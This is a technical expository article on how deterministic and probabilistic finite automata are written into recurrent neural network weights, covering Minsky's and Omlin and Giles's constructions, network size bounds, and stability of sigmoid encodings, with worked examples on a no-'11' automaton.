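# Writing finite automata and rules into recurrent network weights, and reading them back

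## Automata, recurrent networks and what it means for one to carry out the other

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed, finite set of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between states according to a table. A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence step by step, but it carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next, and its weights determine how that vector changes. The two are similar enough that a fixed procedure can turn the table into weights, producing a network that follows the automaton's rules without training on examples. Such a network is *written* (many authors say "constructed" or "programmed"), while a *trained* network gets its weights by fitting examples. Converting weights back into a table is harder.

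The connection between automata and neural networks is about as old as either idea. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a unit that is either on or off. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) credits them, Marvin Minsky (1954) and Stephen Kleene (1956) with the early use of on/off units, and attributes the choice to the analogy with a firing neuron. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) notes that Kleene and Minsky formalised finite automata partly as a discrete model of neural networks. By 1967 Minsky had a method for building automata out of on/off units. Interest returned in the early 1990s, now with units that respond smoothly, because the usual training methods rely on gradients.

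### The automaton

*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) defines a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) by an alphabet of input symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ. "Deterministic" means that each state q and symbol a have exactly one next state, δ(q, a). Some textbooks allow at most one, but sending the missing transitions to a dead state makes the two definitions equivalent. The DFA accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and otherwise rejects the string. A *regular language* is any set of strings that some DFA accepts.

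Take the binary strings that never contain two 1s in a row. Three states are enough to recognise them, with q1 as the start state:

| State | What has happened so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | no "11"; the last symbol was 0, or nothing has come yet | q1 | q2 | accept |
| q2 | no "11"; the last symbol was 1 | q1 | q3 | accept |
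| q3 | "11" has occurred | q3 | q3 | reject |

On the string 0101 the automaton goes from q1 to q1, q2, q1 and q2, and accepts. On 0110 it goes from q1 to q1, q2, q3 and q3, and rejects. The final 0 in the second string doesn't change the outcome, because the automaton cannot leave q3 once it gets there.

Two states would not be enough. The automaton accepts in both q1 and q2, but reading another 1 leads to acceptance from q1 and rejection from q2. The automaton, and any network that replaces it, must therefore keep track of a distinction that does not yet show in its output.

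### The recurrent network

A recurrent network has a *hidden state*, the vector of its unit activations, which it updates with each symbol. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, write the update as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, yₜ), where hₜ is the hidden state and yₜ the symbol at step t. The function f corresponds to δ in a DFA. Unlike a DFA, which has finitely many states, the network can have infinitely many, because its hidden state is a vector of real numbers.

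The network takes numbers as input, so each symbol is usually represented by a *one-hot code*, a vector with a single 1, whose position identifies the symbol, and 0 everywhere else. In the example, the symbol 0 becomes (1, 0) and the symbol 1 becomes (0, 1). The same code works for states, so q1, q2 and q3 become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

There are two common ways to combine the old hidden state with the new symbol x(t). A network with *first-order weights*, the type that Jeffrey Elman made popular in 1990, adds their contributions:

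hᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + Σₖ Vᵢₖ xₖ(t) + bᵢ )

A network with *second-order weights* multiplies each state unit by each input unit first, and puts a weight on the product:

hᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t−1) xₖ(t) + bᵢ )

In both, bᵢ is a constant called the bias and g is the activation function. In an on/off unit, g outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. A smooth unit typically uses the sigmoid g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

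Second-order weights suit automata because, as Omlin and Giles point out, the product hⱼxₖ corresponds directly to one transition. If both codes are one-hot, the product equals 1 only when the automaton is in state j and the current symbol is k. The rule "from q1, on 1, go to q2" therefore has a weight of its own, W₂₁₂, so anyone who wants to change that rule knows which weight to edit.

First-order weights have no such slot, and for some automata the sum cannot express the table. One example is an automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Its unit for "even" must switch on after (even, 0) and (odd, 1), and stay off after (even, 1) and (odd, 0). But the unit's inputs in the first two cases add up to the same total as its inputs in the last two, so the first two cannot both be above a threshold while the last two are both below it. The no-11 automaton does not have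 this problem, and Minsky's construction avoids it for every DFA by giving a unit to each pair of state and symbol.

### What "implements" means

The criterion in Omlin and Giles is short: a network implements a DFA if the two give identical output for all input strings. "All" takes in strings of every length, so no list of trials can establish it. A proof can go through a *decoding function* s instead, which assigns a state of the automaton to every hidden state that the network can reach. It has to meet three conditions:

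1. s(h₀), the decoding of the initial hidden state, is the automaton's start state.
2. For every reachable hidden state h and every symbol a, s(f(h, a)) = δ(s(h), a). Running the network one step and then decoding gives the same state as decoding first and then looking up the table.
3. The network's output at h is "accept" exactly when s(h) is an accepting state.

The first condition establishes the match for the empty string. The second extends it from any string to every string one symbol longer, and the third ensures that matching states give matching verdicts. Given the first and third conditions, correctness on every string therefore follows from showing that a single step is correct at every hidden state that can occur. Cotterell and colleagues prove Minsky's construction correct by this kind of induction.

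How hard the second condition is to meet depends on the units. A network with D on/off units has at most 2ᴰ hidden states, and if it uses a one-hot code for states, s only has to read off the position of the 1. With smooth units, many different vectors stand for the same state. For example, if s picks the largest activation, both (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.71, 0.30, 0.16) decode to q1. The next step must be correct from either vector, and from whatever vector the network has drifted to after ten thousand symbols.

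If a network and an automaton give the same verdict on every string, and the automaton has the fewest possible states, then a decoding from hidden states to automaton states exists. Suppose two strings bring the network to the same hidden state. Whatever symbols follow, the network gives both the same verdict, and so does the automaton. Because the automaton has no superfluous states, the two strings must have led it to the same state. The decoding need not be simple, however, and one that amounts to a lookup table of a million vectors would explain very little. In a written network, the designer picks the decoding first and sets the weights to fit it.

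Whether a trained network meets these conditions has to be tested. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained recurrent networks on about 500 random regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and then fitted decoders from hidden states to automaton states. They measured the second condition directly, as the share of steps at which decoding the new hidden state gives the same result as applying δ to the decoded old one. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones. The accuracy for individual states was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew, but it improved when they merged a few automaton states into "superstates". Because any merging makes decoding easier, they compared their merges with random ones, and theirs did better.

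Merging states can change which strings an automaton accepts. In the no-11 automaton, merging q1 and q2 gives a state with two possible transitions on a 1, one back to itself and one to q3. If a string counts as accepted whenever some path ends in an accepting state, the merged machine accepts every binary string. In general, a machine merged this way accepts every string the original did, and possibly others.

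### Why agreement on a test set is weaker

A network can be accurate on a sample without representing the automaton's states. The three-state automaton that accepts binary strings without "11" accepts only 17,711 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, so a network that rejects everything is right on 98.3% of them. Careful experimenters balance accepted and rejected strings, which stops such a network from scoring well, but high accuracy on a balanced sample still doesn't show that a network represents the states.

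In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained a network to recognise simple email addresses until it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. They then ran an extraction method that searches for strings on which the network and a candidate automaton disagree. Within seconds, it found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied. They reported that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

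Some errors also appear only on long strings. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained 27 networks, each on a different specification of system behaviour, using strings of 2 to 64 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 512. (The specifications concern infinite sequences; the team encoded those that eventually repeat as finite strings, which form a regular language.) Beyond the training lengths, 25 of the 27 networks scored above 98%, a good result for trained networks. The other two had perfect scores until their accuracy began to decline, at length 300 for one and 345 for the other, and eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Tests that stopped at length 256, four times the longest training string, would have missed both failures. The automata for both tasks contain an accepting state with no way out, a mirror image of q3,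 and the team suspects that the networks could not keep track of having reached it over the symbols that followed. They have not confirmed this, and they ran each task only once, so 25 out of 27 is a rough figure.

A finite test can be conclusive if the number of states is known. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that the correct labels for all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols identify a DFA with n states. For the three-state no-11 automaton, that means only 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty string. But nobody knows beforehand that a trained network behaves like a three-state machine. Ten on/off units allow 1,024 hidden states. With only that bound, the guarantee requires testing every string of up to 2,046 symbols, which is more than 10⁶¹⁶ strings.

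In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can always decide from a recurrent network's weights whether it computes the same thing as a given probabilistic automaton. Their proof covers networks that assign a numerical weight to each string and whose units output max(0, z), which has no upper limit. It does not apply to a network that accepts or rejects strings and stores its activations in a fixed number of bits, since such a network has finitely many hidden states, though usually far too many to check one by one.

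### Insertion, refinement and extraction

One response to the limits of testing is to start from known rules. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, organized the work of several research groups into a cycle of three stages. *Insertion* turns symbolic rules into a network's layout and starting weights. *Refinement* trains that network on examples, normally by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. *Extraction* reads a corrected set of rules out of the trained network. The stages are largely independent, and many researchers have worked on only one of them.

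Writing rules into networks first appealed to researchers because it reduced the data needed for training. In one of Shavlik's cases, the task was to recognize promoters, the sites in DNA where the expression of a gene begins. The biological literature supplied rough rules, but there were only 53 known promoters and 53 counterexamples to learn from. On this and three other problems, networks that started from imperfect rules made fewer errors than networks with random starting weights when examples were scarce. The advantage disappeared where researchers could collect enough examples. Shavlik concluded that prior knowledge is "worth" some number of training examples, which seems fair, since the rules reduce the number of examples needed but don't improve the accuracy a network can reach with plenty of them. Most of these rules classified a single input at a time. Automata extended the approach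 to rules with a memory, whose output depends on a summary of earlier inputs.

The second attraction was that people could check the network's behaviour. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, gave several reasons to extract rules from a network: to understand what a "black box" has learned, to make a scientific discovery explicit, to explain later decisions, and to pass the result to another program such as a planner. When rules are inserted, a designer who knows the decoding in advance can also prove the verdicts correct before training starts.

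After training, that proof may no longer hold, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose someone writes the no-11 automaton into a network with one unit per state, but the training examples follow a rule that forbids only three 1s in a row. The string 0110 is now acceptable. The correct automaton needs four states, because it has to distinguish one trailing 1 from two, and the network has only three units. Shavlik anticipated that a network built from an incomplete set of rules would be too small, and that training would have to add units. Even when there are enough units, backpropagation may spread the state "q2" over several of them instead of keeping it in the unit with that label. The labels that made the original network readable then no longer describe it.

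## Writing an automaton with on/off units, and how many units it takes

A first-order network with one unit per state cannot track parity, that is, whether a count is even or odd. Minsky's construction avoids this problem by splitting each state according to the symbol that led into it. An automaton with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols becomes a network of |Q||Σ| on/off units, one for each pair (q, a). Unit (q, a) is on when the automaton is in state q and a is the last symbol it read.

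After the split, unit (q, a) should turn on exactly when the previous state leads to q on a and the current symbol is a. The first condition depends only on the previous hidden state, and the second only on the input. A first-order unit can therefore compute their logical AND by adding 1 for each condition that holds and turning on only when the sum is 2.

### Minsky's construction, step by step

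*Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* gives the construction in matrix form:

1. In the recurrent matrix U, put a 1 in row (q′, a′) and column (q, a) if δ(q, a′) = q′, and a 0 otherwise. The column's own symbol a plays no part, so all columns for the same state are identical.
2. In the input matrix V, put a 1 in row (q′, a′) and column a′ if any transition on a′ enters q′, and a 0 everywhere else.
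3. Give every unit a bias of −1, and let it turn on when its total input is above 0.
4. Before the first symbol, turn on any one of the units that belong to the start state.

For the no-11 automaton this gives six units. Each row of the table lists the incoming weights of one unit.

| Unit | U: (q1,0) | (q1,1) | (q2,0) | (q2,1) | (q3,0) | (q3,1) | V: 0 | V: 1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
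| (q1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (q1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (q2,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (q2,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (q3,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (q3,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An output unit with a weight of 1 from each of the four q1 and q2 units gives the verdict "accept" whenever one of them is on. Starting with (q1,0) on, the network processes 0110 like this:

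| Symbol | From the old state (Uh) | From the input (Vx) | Total with bias | Unit that turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 −1 −1 0 0 −1 | (q1,0) |
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 −1 −1 1 −1 0 | (q2,1) |
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 −1 −1 0 −1 1 | (q3,1) |
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 −1 −1 −1 1 0 | (q3,0) |

The last unit belongs to q3, so the network rejects, as the automaton does. In the first step, the old state q1 contributes a 1 to its two possible successors, (q1,0) and (q2,1). The symbol 0 contributes a 1 to the two units it can turn on, (q1,0) and (q3,0), so only (q1,0) receives a 1 from both.

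Because exactly one unit is on at any time, the totals can only be −1, 0 or 1. The function max(0, z), common in modern networks, gives the same result as the on/off step on those values, so the same weights work with either. Two of the six units, (q1,1) and (q2,0), can never turn on because no transition enters q1 on a 1 or q2 on a 0, so a designer could delete them.

*Neuromata* (2016) describes a variant for binary strings that has a unit for each pair of a state and the symbol about to be read. A single input unit connects to every unit (q, 1), which has threshold 2, with weight +1, and to every unit (q, 0), which has threshold 1, with weight −1. A signal from the previous state turns on (q, 1) if the input is 1 and (q, 0) if it is 0. This again takes two units per state, plus one for the output. Second-order weights remove the need to split each state into two units, and Omlin and Giles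 use only |Q| + 1 units with them, although their units are smooth rather than on/off.

### Smaller layouts

For a binary automaton with 10,000 states, Minsky's layout uses 20,000 units, only one of which is on at any moment. This looks wasteful, because fourteen on/off units have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 hidden states, enough to give each automaton state its own code.

Computing the next code is harder than storing the current one. In a network of 14 units that takes one step per symbol, each unit must compute one bit of the new code from 15 bits, which are the old code and the symbol. There are 2 to the power 32,768 functions from 15 bits to one bit. The number of these functions that a single on/off unit can compute is only 2 to a power of order n², where n is the number of inputs (Šíma, 2008, *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*). For 15 inputs, that exponent is in the hundreds. Most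 next-state tables need functions that a single unit can't compute, so the network needs more units for intermediate results.

A. K. Dewdney (1977) found a layout that needs far fewer than |Q||Σ| units. It arranges the states in a square grid, 100 by 100 for 10,000 states, and represents each state by its row and column. That takes 200 units, two of which are on at a time. The unit for row 7 should turn on after the symbol a if a leads from the current state to a state in row 7. The states that meet this condition form a pattern of marked cells on the grid, and the network has to detect whether the current state is one of them. There is one such pattern for each combination of a symbol with a row or column.

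A single on/off unit can detect some patterns. It receives one weight from the current row and one from the current column, and it turns on if their sum is above a threshold. This is enough for any set of cells within one row or one column, and for any staircase-shaped block in a corner. It isn't enough for two cells on a diagonal when the other two corners of their square must stay unmarked, which is the parity problem again. Dewdney therefore cuts each pattern into pieces of two sorts:

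- Cells that all lie in one row or one column. One unit detects these.
- Cells of which no two share a row or a column. After renumbering the rows and columns, they lie on a diagonal, and a diagonal is the overlap of two staircases. Two units detect the staircases and a third combines them.

A pattern with N² marked cells needs at most about 2N pieces. An average pattern has √|Q| marked cells, so it needs on the order of |Q|^(1/4) pieces. There are on the order of |Σ|√|Q| patterns, so the total is on the order of |Σ||Q|^(3/4) units. The network also becomes slower, because each transition now takes one update to detect pieces, others to combine them, and a last one to select the result that fits the current symbol.

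Piotr Indyk (1995) reduced the total to order |Σ|√|Q| with a shorter code and a better way of cutting patterns into pieces. He represents each state by four digits in base |Q|^(1/4). For 10,000 states the base is 10, so each state is a four-digit number, and 40 units, ten per digit, hold the code. For two symbols there are only 80 patterns, such as "on symbol a, the third digit becomes 7". These patterns are larger, averaging 1,000 marked cells, and Indyk cuts them into pieces with at most one marked cell per column. Two units detect each piece by testing whether a row weight and a column weight add up to an exact value. One unit checks that the sum is not too low, and the other checks that it is not too high. The number of pieces stays small only if the numbering of the states spreads each pattern's cells evenly. Indyk proved that a suitable numbering always exists by showing that a random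 one has a non-zero chance of working.

Horne and Hush (1993), in *Bounds on the Complexity of Recurrent Neural Network Implementations of Finite State Machines*, had already shown by a different method that order √|Q| units are enough for binary alphabets. They encode each state in the fewest possible bits, ⌈log₂|Q|⌉, and treat the next-state table as a Boolean function of that code and the symbol. By an older theorem of Oleg Lupanov, a layered network of about √|Q| on/off units can compute this function. When the code is 14 bits long, 14 units are enough to carry the state from one symbol to the next, but computing the next state takes on the order of a hundred.

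### Why the savings stop there

Horne and Hush use a counting argument to limit how small a network can be. There are at least (2m)^m different minimal machines with m states that read bits and output a bit at each step. Singling out one of them takes at least m log₂(2m) bits, about 143,000 for 10,000 states. A written network can hold this information only in its weights, biases and choice of connections, so the limit depends on how many bits a network of k units can hold.

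If the weights are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of k, then k² weights hold on the order of k² log k bits. Reaching m log m bits therefore requires k to be at least of order √m. *Neuromata* states that most automata need at least this order of units when the weights are limited in this way, so Indyk's construction is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Later papers often shorten the claim. For example, *Robust Optimal-Size Synfire Ring Automata* (2019) refers only to a network of "optimal size".

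Removing the limit on the weights weakens the bound, because a unit with k inputs can then compute about 2 to the power k² functions, so k such units can encode about k³ bits. Alon, Dewdney and Ott (1991), in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets*, proved the resulting lower bound of order (m log m)^(1/3). Tighter restrictions strengthen the bound. The next table applies the same count to four kinds of network and gives the sizes for 10,000 states. It omits all constants, including the factor of 2 for the binary alphabet, so the last column shows only how fast the numbers grow.

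| Restriction on the network | Bits that k units can hold | Units needed, at least | Best construction described here | Needed / achieved for 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | k³ | (m log m)^(1/3) | √m | 51 / 100 |
| Weights up to a fixed power of k | k² log k | √m | √m (Indyk) | 100 / 100 |
| Weights and thresholds of −1 or 1 only | k² | √(m log m) | √(m log m) (Horne and Hush) | 365 / 365 |
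| Two inputs per unit | k log k | m | m (Horne and Hush) | 10,000 / 10,000 |

On the same scale, Dewdney's construction comes to 1,000 and Minsky's to 10,000.

Horne and Hush found that restricting weights to −1 and 1 multiplies the number of units needed by only √(log m), which is eight for a machine with 18 × 10¹⁸ states. Limiting the number of connections per unit has a much larger effect, because it removes the whole saving in units. (For layered networks, Horne and Hush proved their lower bounds assuming that only ⌈log₂ m⌉ units carry the state forward, and they left open whether a longer code would need fewer units overall.) Alon and colleagues similarly concluded that under "mild" restrictions on local structure, which they considered almost necessary in practice, the number of units has to grow in proportion to m. If an engineer has to build the network from simple parts, Minsky's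 layout is therefore within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

The constants also matter at realistic sizes. With 10,000 states and two symbols, Indyk's 80 patterns have 80,000 marked cells in total. Each piece holds at most 100 cells, so there are at least 800 pieces. At three units per piece, the network needs at least 2,400 units, well below Minsky's 20,000 but far above 100.

In a compact code, units also no longer correspond to individual states. In Minsky's layout, the unit that is on identifies the current state. Redirecting one transition means moving a 1 from one row to another in the columns of a single state, and sometimes adding a 1 to V. In Indyk's layout, the unit for "third digit is 7" is on in 1,000 of the 10,000 states, which may have nothing else in common because the numbering was chosen to spread cells evenly. Changing one transition alters up to four pairs of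 patterns, and the designer may have to recut their pieces. The state can still be decoded quickly, but a person needs the numbering to interpret it.

### Automata that compress almost completely

The worst case says little about automata with a regular structure. The no-11 automaton itself fits into two on/off units, the fewest that can distinguish three states. Let x(t) be 1 if the current symbol is 1 and 0 if it is 0, and let "step" stand for the on/off function:

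h₁(t) = step( x(t) − 0.5 )

h₂(t) = step( h₁(t−1) + 2h₂(t−1) + x(t) − 1.5 )

Unit h₁ is on if the last symbol was 1. Unit h₂ turns on when two 1s come in a row, and its self-connection of weight 2 keeps it on until the end. On 0110 the pair (h₁, h₂) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the network rejects because h₂ is on. No unit stands for q1, which is represented by both units being off. The network is still easy to read because each unit tracks a fact that matters to the rule. Using fewer units makes a network harder to read mainly when the on/off patterns are assigned to states arbitrarily.

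The same approach works for whole families of automata. An *n-gram* memory keeps only the last n − 1 symbols. With ten symbols and n = 5, the automaton can be in any of 10⁴ = 10,000 states once four symbols have arrived. A network needs only four slots, each holding one symbol in binary. At every step, each symbol moves down one slot, the oldest drops out and the new one enters at the top. Moving a bit takes a single weight from one unit to another, so no extra units are needed. In *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) give the exact size as (n − 1)⌈log₂(|Σ| + 1)⌉ units, where |Σ| is the number of symbols and the added 1 is a code for an empty slot, which comes to 16 units in this example.

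To check that nested brackets of b types match, with nesting no deeper than n, an automaton has to keep a list of the brackets still open, and there are on the order of bⁿ possible lists. John Hewitt and colleagues (2020) showed that a recurrent network can do this with on the order of n log b units, the fewest that can store such a list. They suggested this as a reason why recurrent networks handle the nested structure of human language well.

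The network treats the list as a stack. An opening bracket pushes everything down one slot and enters at the top, and a closing bracket removes the top entry and moves the rest up. The network has one bank of units for each direction of shift, and the input symbol switches off the bank that doesn't apply. The next step adds the two banks together, which recovers the list because one of them is all zeros. Svete and colleagues count 2n⌈log₂(b + 1)⌉ units, half as many as in the original construction, which also stored the complement of every bit. With ten types of bracket (b = 10) nested up to four deep (n = 4), the network needs 32 units to represent the 11,111 possible lists.

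Svete and colleagues also found that the compression is possible whenever the memory has a fixed number of slots, the symbols fall into a few groups that each rearrange the slots in one fixed linear way, and whatever enters or clears a slot depends only on the symbol. N-gram memories meet these conditions without any hierarchy, so the compression doesn't depend on nesting. This weakens the suggestion that recurrent networks have a built-in preference for hierarchical languages, at least as far as size is concerned. Svete and colleagues leave open whether training would find such compact encodings.

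### When the automaton also carries probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every string, usually by giving the probability of each next symbol in turn. A *probabilistic automaton* does this by giving each state a probability for each next symbol and a probability of stopping. Suppose that in q1 of the no-11 automaton, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and the string ends with probability 0.2. In q2, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.8, and the string ends with probability 0.2. The string 010 then has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.024, and any string containing "11" has probability 0.

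Minsky's layout can handle this case with one more matrix. The matrix's column for unit (q, a) holds the logarithms of q's probabilities, with −∞ for a probability of zero. Only one unit is on, so multiplying the matrix by the hidden state selects that unit's column. The *softmax* function, which exponentiates scores and scales them to add up to 1, then turns the logarithms back into probabilities.

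The compact codes still track the state correctly, but they cannot represent arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. In a network with D on/off units, the score for a given next symbol is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on. Each symbol therefore has only D adjustable weights, and sums of these weights cannot in general match freely chosen probabilities for more than D states. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* concludes that arbitrary probabilities require a number of units of order |Q||Σ|, so Minsky's layout is optimal up to a constant factor. The paper proves the growth with |Q| and with |Σ| separately, using different families of automata. Growth with |Σ| can drop to log |Σ| if no two symbols lead from one state to the same next state, as in an n-gram model.

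The 16-unit n-gram memory can store any four symbols, but an n-gram model estimated from text may have a separate probability distribution for each of the 10,000 combinations, and 16 output weights per symbol cannot reproduce them all. Svete and colleagues therefore add a condition to their theorem that the scores must be a linear function of the stored bits, plus a constant for each symbol. Fewer units can also suffice if the table of probabilities has low rank, meaning that every state's entries are combinations of a few basic patterns.

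Some probabilistic automata generate probabilities that no on/off network can reproduce, whatever its size. An on/off network with D units is equivalent to a deterministic probabilistic automaton with at most 2ᴰ states, so it can produce only finitely many different next-symbol distributions. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* gives an example that has only a few states but produces infinitely many distributions. After an initial a, the automaton moves at random to one of two states, one of which repeats b with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each further b makes it more likely that the automaton is in the 0.9 state, so the probability of another b keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it.

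## Keeping the automaton intact with smooth units

Gradient methods cannot train on/off units. The output of such a unit is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the error, and backpropagation cannot determine which way to adjust the weight. A sigmoid unit responds to every small change. Writing rules into a network and then correcting them by training therefore requires sigmoid units or something equally smooth. Omlin and Giles also mention that smooth units suit analogue hardware.

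A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. In a network with one unit per state, every unit that should be off therefore still sends out a small positive signal, or leak, which the recurrent connections feed back at every step. A leak of 0.02 is harmless in a single step, but over ten thousand symbols it might build up until the wrong unit is on. Something similar often happens in trained networks. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) describes how the clusters of hidden states that stand for different automaton states start to blur on strings longer than the training examples, and finally merge.

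Larger weights push the units' outputs closer to 0 or 1, which is called *saturation*. Infinite weights would turn each sigmoid back into an on/off unit. Omlin and Giles proved that finite weights are enough to keep the states distinct on strings of any length, and worked out how large the weights have to be.

### The Omlin and Giles encoding

The encoding uses second-order weights and a one-hot code for the input. An automaton with n states and m symbols becomes a network of n state units, one for each state, plus a *response unit* that gives the verdict. A single number H, the *rule strength*, sets the size of all the weights:

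1. For each transition δ(qⱼ, aₖ) = qᵢ, set Wᵢⱼₖ to +H, so that unit j turns on unit i when the symbol is aₖ.
2. If the transition leaves qⱼ (that is, if i ≠ j), set Wⱼⱼₖ to −H, so that unit j turns itself off.
3. Set W₀ⱼₖ, the weight from unit j to the response unit, to +H if qᵢ is an accepting state and to −H if it is not.
4. Leave every other weight at 0, and give every unit a bias of −H/2.
5. Before the first symbol, set the start state's unit to 1 and the other state units to 0. Set the response unit to 1 if the start state is accepting and to 0 if not.

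The network accepts a string if the response unit's output is above 0.5 after the last symbol. The response unit sends no signal to the other units. Each pair of state and symbol uses at most three weights, so the network has at most 3mn non-zero weights.

Only the weights for the current symbol matter at any step, because the input is one-hot. Each unit therefore computes

new output = g( H(s − ½) )

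where g is the sigmoid and s is a sum of old state-unit outputs, each added if its weight is +H and subtracted if its weight is −H. For the no-11 automaton the sums are:

| Unit | s when the symbol is 0 | s when the symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | h₁ + h₂ | −h₁ |
| q2 | −h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
| q3 | h₃ | h₂ + h₃ |
| response | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | h₁ − h₂ − h₃ |

This uses 15 of the 18 permitted non-zero weights. At H = 8, the start vector is (1, 0, 0). After a 1, unit q1 outputs g(8 × −1.5) = 0.000006, unit q2 outputs g(8 × 0.5) = 0.982, and unit q3 outputs g(8 × −0.5) = 0.018. The automaton is in q2, and only the q2 unit is on. The next table shows the network's outputs for the accepted string 101010101 at two values of H. Each cell lists the outputs of q1, q2 and q3, then that of the response unit.

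| Read so far | H = 8 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000006, 0.982, 0.018; 0.982 | 0.011, 0.818, 0.182; 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.979, 0.000007, 0.021; 0.976 | 0.728, 0.019, 0.278; 0.608 |
| 101 | 0.000007, 0.979, 0.021; 0.975 | 0.024, 0.652, 0.352; 0.448 |
| 101010101 | 0.000007, 0.979, 0.021; 0.975 | 0.041, 0.506, 0.530; 0.187 |

At H = 8 the activations stop changing to three decimals after the third symbol. The q3 unit is not fully off, but it stays at 0.021 however long the alternation continues. At H = 3 the q3 unit climbs from 0.182 to 0.530, although the string never contains "11". The network already misclassifies the string after 101, when the response unit is at 0.448. By the ninth symbol q3 is more active than q2, so choosing the state with the largest activation also gives the wrong answer.

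### When the leak settles and when it grows

A stability proof has to cover every string, so it must account for the largest leak any unit could receive. A unit that should stay off has a weight of +H from the unit of each state that leads to it on the current symbol, and all of those units should be off too. The automaton's *in-degree*, D, is the largest number of states that one symbol takes to the same next state. In the no-11 automaton, D is 2, because 0 leads to q1 from both q1 and q2, and 1 leads to q3 from both q2 and q3.

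Let ℓₜ be an upper limit on all the signals that should be off at step t. A unit that should stay off then has a sum s of at most Dℓₜ. Since the sigmoid is an increasing function, its next output is at most

ℓₜ₊₁ = g( H(Dℓₜ − ½) ), starting from ℓ₀ = 0.

The rest of the proof concerns only this one sequence of numbers. With D = 2 and H = 8, it rises through 0.018, 0.024 and 0.026 and settles at 0.028. If H is 6 instead, it rises through 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56 to 0.98, and the units that should be off are on.

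The sequence settles if it meets a *fixed point*, a value x that the update maps to itself. Solving x = g(H(Dx − ½)) for H gives

H = 2 ln((1 − x)/x) / (1 − 2Dx).

For D of 2 or more, this expression goes to infinity as x approaches 0 and again as x approaches 1/(2D), with a minimum in between. If H is above the minimum, there are two fixed points in that range. The lower one, ℓ\*, is stable, and the leak settles there. The upper one, ℓ°, is a tipping point: a leak that got past it would grow until it reached a third fixed point near 1. If H is below the minimum, neither of the two exists, and nothing stops the leak on its way up. (When D is 1, the tipping point is always at 0.5, and the lower fixed point exists when H is above 4.)

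Setting the derivative of the expression to zero locates the minimum, at the x for which

2Dx( 1 + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x) ) = 1,

and the threshold on H is then 1/(Dx(1 − x)). This is equivalent to the lemma in Omlin and Giles, and gives these values:

| In-degree D | x at the threshold | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 16.9 |

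The threshold rises slowly. A hundredfold increase in D takes it from 4 to about 17.

The unit that should turn on must also stay high. It receives a high signal from the previous state's unit, and in the worst case it loses a little through its own −H self-connection, because it was leaking while it was off. Leaks from other units with a weight of +H can only help, so the proof ignores them. If pₜ is the lower limit on the high signal, then

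pₜ₊₁ = g( H(pₜ − ℓₜ − ½) ), starting from p₀ = 1.

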